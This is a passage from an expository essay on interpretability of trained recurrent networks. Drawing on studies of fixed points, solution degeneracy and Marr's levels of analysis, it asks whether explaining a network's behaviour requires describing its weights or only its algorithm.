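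The 2025 account best explains how the network finds a route for a single box, but not how it decides which box to move next. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

A stricter test would be to write the proposed rules as a separate program and compare its moves with the network's, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with their account of negation. The levels where the moves differ would show how much the network's moves depend on the order of the boxes and on the 21 channels still unlabeled.

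## Does the wiring matter if different wiring can run the same algorithm?

Four other Sokoban networks, trained from different starting weights, also built their plans by extending paths from both ends. If five networks with different weights plan in much the same way, an explanation of how they plan may not need to mention the weights. The general argument for leaving out the wiring (the units, gates and weights) has three premises.

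1. Networks with different wiring can carry out the same algorithm.
2. An explanation of a behaviour should leave out whatever makes no difference to that behaviour.
3. Among networks that carry out the same algorithm, differences in wiring make no difference to the behaviour.

An explanation of the behaviour should therefore state the algorithm and omit the wiring. The claim is only that it doesn't matter which set of weights a network has, as long as they run the algorithm. Changing a single weight can still change the network's answers. The third premise doesn't follow from the first, but it is easy to overlook because it seems to.

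The best-known statements of this reasoning are about the level above the algorithm. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, quotes the psychologist John Anderson, who wrote in 1991 that "all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same". Anderson wanted to explain behaviour by the problem a mind has to solve and the environment it is in, so his explanations leave out the algorithm as well as the wiring. Chater and Oaksford similarly complained in 1999 that mechanistic explanations make the mind look like a collection of arbitrary mechanisms.

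Marr accepted only part of this argument. He wrote that there is a wide choice at each level and that each level raises issues "rather independent of the other two", which supports the first premise. He also compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But he was objecting to studying only neurons, and he held that a complete understanding requires all three levels.

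### One arrangement in four designs

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks to find out what different networks have in common. They used simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and one other gated design, and varied the squashing function, the number of units and the penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 different random starts.

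In one task, three channels occasionally deliver a 1 or a −1, and the network must keep reporting the last value from each. The typical network held each of the eight possible combinations at a stable fixed point, and these points formed the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others, so an input can move the state from one corner to another.

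Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared these arrangements by starting each network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recording which fixed point it reached. The resulting tables were very similar across all four designs, but the geometry of the activity differed. When they looked for weighted sums of one network's units that matched weighted sums of another's, the networks grouped by design and squashing function.

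This difference in geometry reveals little about how the networks do the task. On a different task, some untrained networks resembled trained ones more than trained networks with different squashing functions resembled each other.

That task was to add up one of two noisy inputs, chosen by a cue, and ignore the other. Every design kept a running total on an approximate line attractor, as the sentiment networks did. The simple networks did this with a single pattern of activity whose eigenvalue was 1, while the gated networks spread the total over many patterns with eigenvalues near 1. This is good evidence that different wiring can carry out one algorithm. (For networks without squashing functions, a change of coordinates proves the point directly.)

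The agreement is less complete than the word "universality" suggests. Comparing fixed points requires every network to have the same number of them, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10 per cent of the networks, but they are the ones most likely to work differently. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points also varied with the squashing function.

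### Is the arrangement the algorithm?

Training may favour stable fixed points even when a task doesn't require them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this by training one network in the usual way and then a second with an extra penalty. The penalty increased with how well a weighted sum of the second network's activity could predict the first network's. They excluded the part of the activity that the output layer reads, because two networks that do the same task must agree there.

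On the three-channel memory task, the second network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight combinations. Its activity oscillated, but it still stored the values, with slight imperfections in its output. A third network, required to differ from the first two, had unstable fixed points at the corners of the cube. It performed moderately better than the ordinary networks when the input was very noisy.

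Any network that does this task must distinguish at least eight states, by the counting argument that applies to every task. So to the extent that the ordinary and penalised networks answer correctly, they implement the same eight-state machine, but they store its states differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that different designs shared both an algorithm and a way of storing its states. The shared way of storing states comes at least partly from the training method.

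### When training finds different algorithms

Networks trained on the same task don't necessarily run the same algorithm, even though one algorithm can run on many networks. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 simple recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on a timing task and found several algorithms among them. In this task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, which came 20 to 50 steps later during training, and must produce a "go" pulse after an equal interval.

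Some networks measured the two intervals in separate regions of their state space. Others used a single path for both, where the "ready" pulse starts a countdown towards "go" and the "set" pulse moves the state to another point on the path. The two methods give the same answers on the training intervals. But if the "set" pulse is late enough, a network with a single path finishes its countdown and produces "go" before "set" arrives.

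Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a small graph of the regions its activity passes through and the inputs that move it between them. Four graphs accounted for 93 per cent of the networks. When they trained GRUs and LSTMs on the same task, some graphs appeared in all three designs, but the most common one among the GRUs appeared in none of the 400 simple networks. The design of a network can therefore influence which algorithm it learns, even when several would solve the task.

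These results seem to contradict those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. Turner and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. A network that must give an informative output at every step has less freedom than one that must give one only at the end. They also tested the adding task and found that networks differed in degree but not in kind on unusual inputs.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much separately trained networks differ. They trained 3,400 simple recurrent networks on four tasks, usually 50 for each setting, and compared them in three ways:

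- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or of the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent ones, and compared the rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.
- For weights, they compared the recurrent matrices after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

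The table shows the effect of increasing each of four factors. "Feature learning" is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using the random patterns it started with.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
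| Number of units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics converged while their weights moved apart, which fits the first premise well. However, the comparison of weights exaggerates the differences. It is

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P \rVert$$

where $P$ ranges over all ways of reordering the units and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure doesn't allow for sign flips, which also leave the behaviour of a tanh network unchanged. In the earlier pair of units that refreshed each other, reversing one unit's sign turns both weights of 0.49 into −0.49. The measure then gives a distance of 1.39 between two equivalent networks, although the size of each matrix is only 0.99. Harder tasks also make training change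 the weights more, so part of the growing distance may come from equivalent networks that the measure counts as different.

The feature learning row is a problem for the third premise. Networks with more similar dynamics on the training task behaved less similarly on longer trials. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, and the dynamics were more similar but not identical. Still, the result shows that similar activity on familiar input doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on other input.

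Differences between training runs also limit what a study of one network can establish. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task, with the same measure of error, developed different internal structures. But the relative independence of the units that produce the theta rhythm largely persisted across runs. Some facts about the wiring can therefore hold across networks too, like the gate pattern that nearly all the Italian agreement networks shared.

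### Two ways to remember a number

Two networks can carry out the same algorithm and still behave differently. For example, a network might have to receive a number and report it two steps later. The obvious algorithm is to store the number without changing it.

One network has a single unit that keeps its value, and the other is a chain of three units. In the chain, the third unit receives one hundredth of the input and passes ten times its value to the second, which passes ten times its value to the first. The first unit's value is the chain's output. The table shows both networks after they receive the number 1.

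| Step | Single unit (output) | Chain: third unit | Chain: second unit | Chain: first unit (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chain's state map is $m = u_1 + 10u_2 + 100u_3$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the values of its units. The map is linear, so it is not contrived. Because $m$ equals 1 at steps 0, 1 and 2, the chain also stores the number unchanged for as long as the task requires.

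If noise adds 0.01 to the single unit and to the chain's third unit at step 0, the single unit outputs 1.01 at step 2, while the chain outputs 2. If the network has to wait one step longer than in training, the single unit still gives the right answer, but the chain gives 0.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed this choice in continuous-time linear networks. When they favoured small weights, the best network held the number in one lasting pattern, which is also what ordinary training finds. When they favoured low activity, the best networks resembled the chain, with some feedback added, and were the most sensitive to noise. In those networks, the most active patterns were not the ones that most affected the output. In the chain, for example, a change of 0.01 in the nearly inactive third unit is enough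 to double the answer.

### What the shared algorithm leaves unexplained

In larger networks too, wiring affects behaviour in ways the shared algorithm doesn't predict. It can produce characteristic errors, such as the chain's sensitivity to noise, and it can limit the length of input a network handles correctly. The LSTM that Lan and colleagues built by hand recognised far longer strings than the best one they trained. If both networks work by counting, the difference must come from how accurately their weights implement it.

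Networks that seem to follow the same algorithm can also respond differently to damage. Removing a single unit could reduce the English agreement network to chance accuracy, but not the Italian ones. The languages differ too, so wiring may not explain the whole difference. The algorithm includes a variable for the subject's number but doesn't specify which units store it, so a researcher can't use it to predict how many units they would have to remove.

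Turner and colleagues give an example involving unfamiliar input. They trained networks to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks remembered the first pulse by staying near a fixed point, and others by following a closed loop, with a different loop for each size. Both kinds did well on the training data, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the output of one network that used loops began to oscillate. Turner and colleagues describe the solutions they found as distinct algorithms. That seems right for the two ways of measuring an interval, which use different steps. But networks with loops and networks with fixed points both store the first pulse and compare it with the second, so in the terms used here they differ in implementation.

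A defender of the argument has two replies. The first is to limit the behaviour being explained to correct answers on familiar input, without noise or damage. The third premise is then true almost by definition, and the explanation can leave out the wiring. But it also leaves out the network's mistakes, which are often what researchers most want to explain.

The other reply is to make the algorithm more exact. For example, the chain's algorithm could be to keep the number for two steps and then discard it, and a trained counter's could specify its slightly unequal steps up and down. This is a fair way to explain limits on length. But the sizes of those steps come from the network's internal behaviour, so the more exact algorithm's accuracy depends on studying the implementation. The reply also fails to explain the effects of damage, because no step of an algorithm corresponds to removing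 one of several units that hold the same variable.

Even where the argument works, it concerns what an explanation should contain, not how researchers find it, so an explanation that doesn't mention the wiring may still depend on evidence from inside the network. The networks that reproduced a training interval all gave the same output, so researchers could not tell from the output which method a network used. But when Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the networks' activity during those intervals, it identified the type of graph more often than chance.

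### Four views of how the levels relate

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level explains something the others don't. The algorithmic level identifies design principles, which are patterns of organisation that have the same effect in many different mechanisms. In their example from cell biology, two components that inhibit each other form a switch that stays in whichever position it was last pushed into, for a wide range of inhibition strengths.

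Trained networks support this view. In the English agreement network, the two number units push each other's gates shut, and in the Sokoban network, path channels for different directions suppress each other. The networks have different designs and learned different tasks, but in both, mutual inhibition tends to leave one side active. However, a network may not be organised this neatly throughout. ARC has found no design principle for most of the units in its 16-unit network.

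Bechtel and Shagrir also stress Marr's question of why a system computes what it does, which they answer by looking at its environment. The algorithm and wiring wouldn't explain this. For example, the brain circuit that controls eye position adds up velocity signals over time because position is the sum of past movements. Nested sentences are rare, which may be why the networks trained on Italian can carry only one grammatical number over a distance.

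Love gives the algorithmic level a different role, which is to link behaviour to the brain. Behaviour rules out some algorithms, and measurements of the brain rule out others. He argues that even a scanner that recorded every neuron at every moment would not by itself tell anyone how to teach students or treat depression. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks, and their experience supports him, since complete access to the weights has not been enough to explain ARC's network.

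Love recommends starting with a well-specified algorithm, fitting it to people's behaviour, and looking for brain activity that follows its internal quantities. The probes of the arithmetic GRU worked in much the same way, and both methods can find a quantity that the system doesn't use. The algorithm doesn't always have to come first. Researchers found the plane that handles "not" in the sentiment network before they wrote down an algorithm for it.

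Some philosophers who study mechanisms think an algorithm is an incomplete explanation rather than a separate one, and that adding the units and weights completes it. Bechtel and Shagrir quote Piccinini and Craver, who call descriptions at the upper levels "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations". The trained counter fits this view well. The description "it counts" can be refined to "it counts in slightly unequal steps", and then to an account of the gates that produce those steps. Each version predicts more of the network's failures.

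The view works less well where detail adds nothing. In a network without squashing functions, the values of single units depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so listing them doesn't improve predictions of the output. The eight-state machine is also hard to regard as an incomplete account of one network, because it is true of both LSTMs and simple recurrent networks. Adding one network's weights would make it true of that network only. Other mechanists avoid this difficulty by treating the levels as different abstractions from one model, each useful for some questions.

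Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, rejects the scheme as a default framework for neuroscience, though he grants that it has some value. He objects, among other things, that the levels aren't separate in biological systems. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that if the connection is the computation, as connectionists believe, then Marr was "absolutely wrong". The interval networks support a moderate version of this objection, because their design affected which algorithm they learned. The results of the memory task conflict with the stronger version, because four designs with very different connections kept track of the same eight states.

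Pillow also objects that the scheme is arbitrary. His example is a recurrent network, which could belong to any of the three levels depending on how a researcher frames the problem. This is a difficulty when the network is a model of the brain, but it largely disappears when the network itself is what researchers want to explain, because its task, algorithm and weights then belong to different levels.

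Pillow also complains that Marr favoured the computational level and wanted researchers to start there. Pillow thinks it often makes more sense to look at the data first, and points out that Marr's own theory of vision led to dead ends in computer vision. The Sokoban studies support him, since researchers had to look inside the network to see that it extends paths from both ends. The agreement studies are closer to what Marr recommended. Grammar determines which noun the verb must match, so Lakretz and colleagues knew what to look for among 1,300 units.
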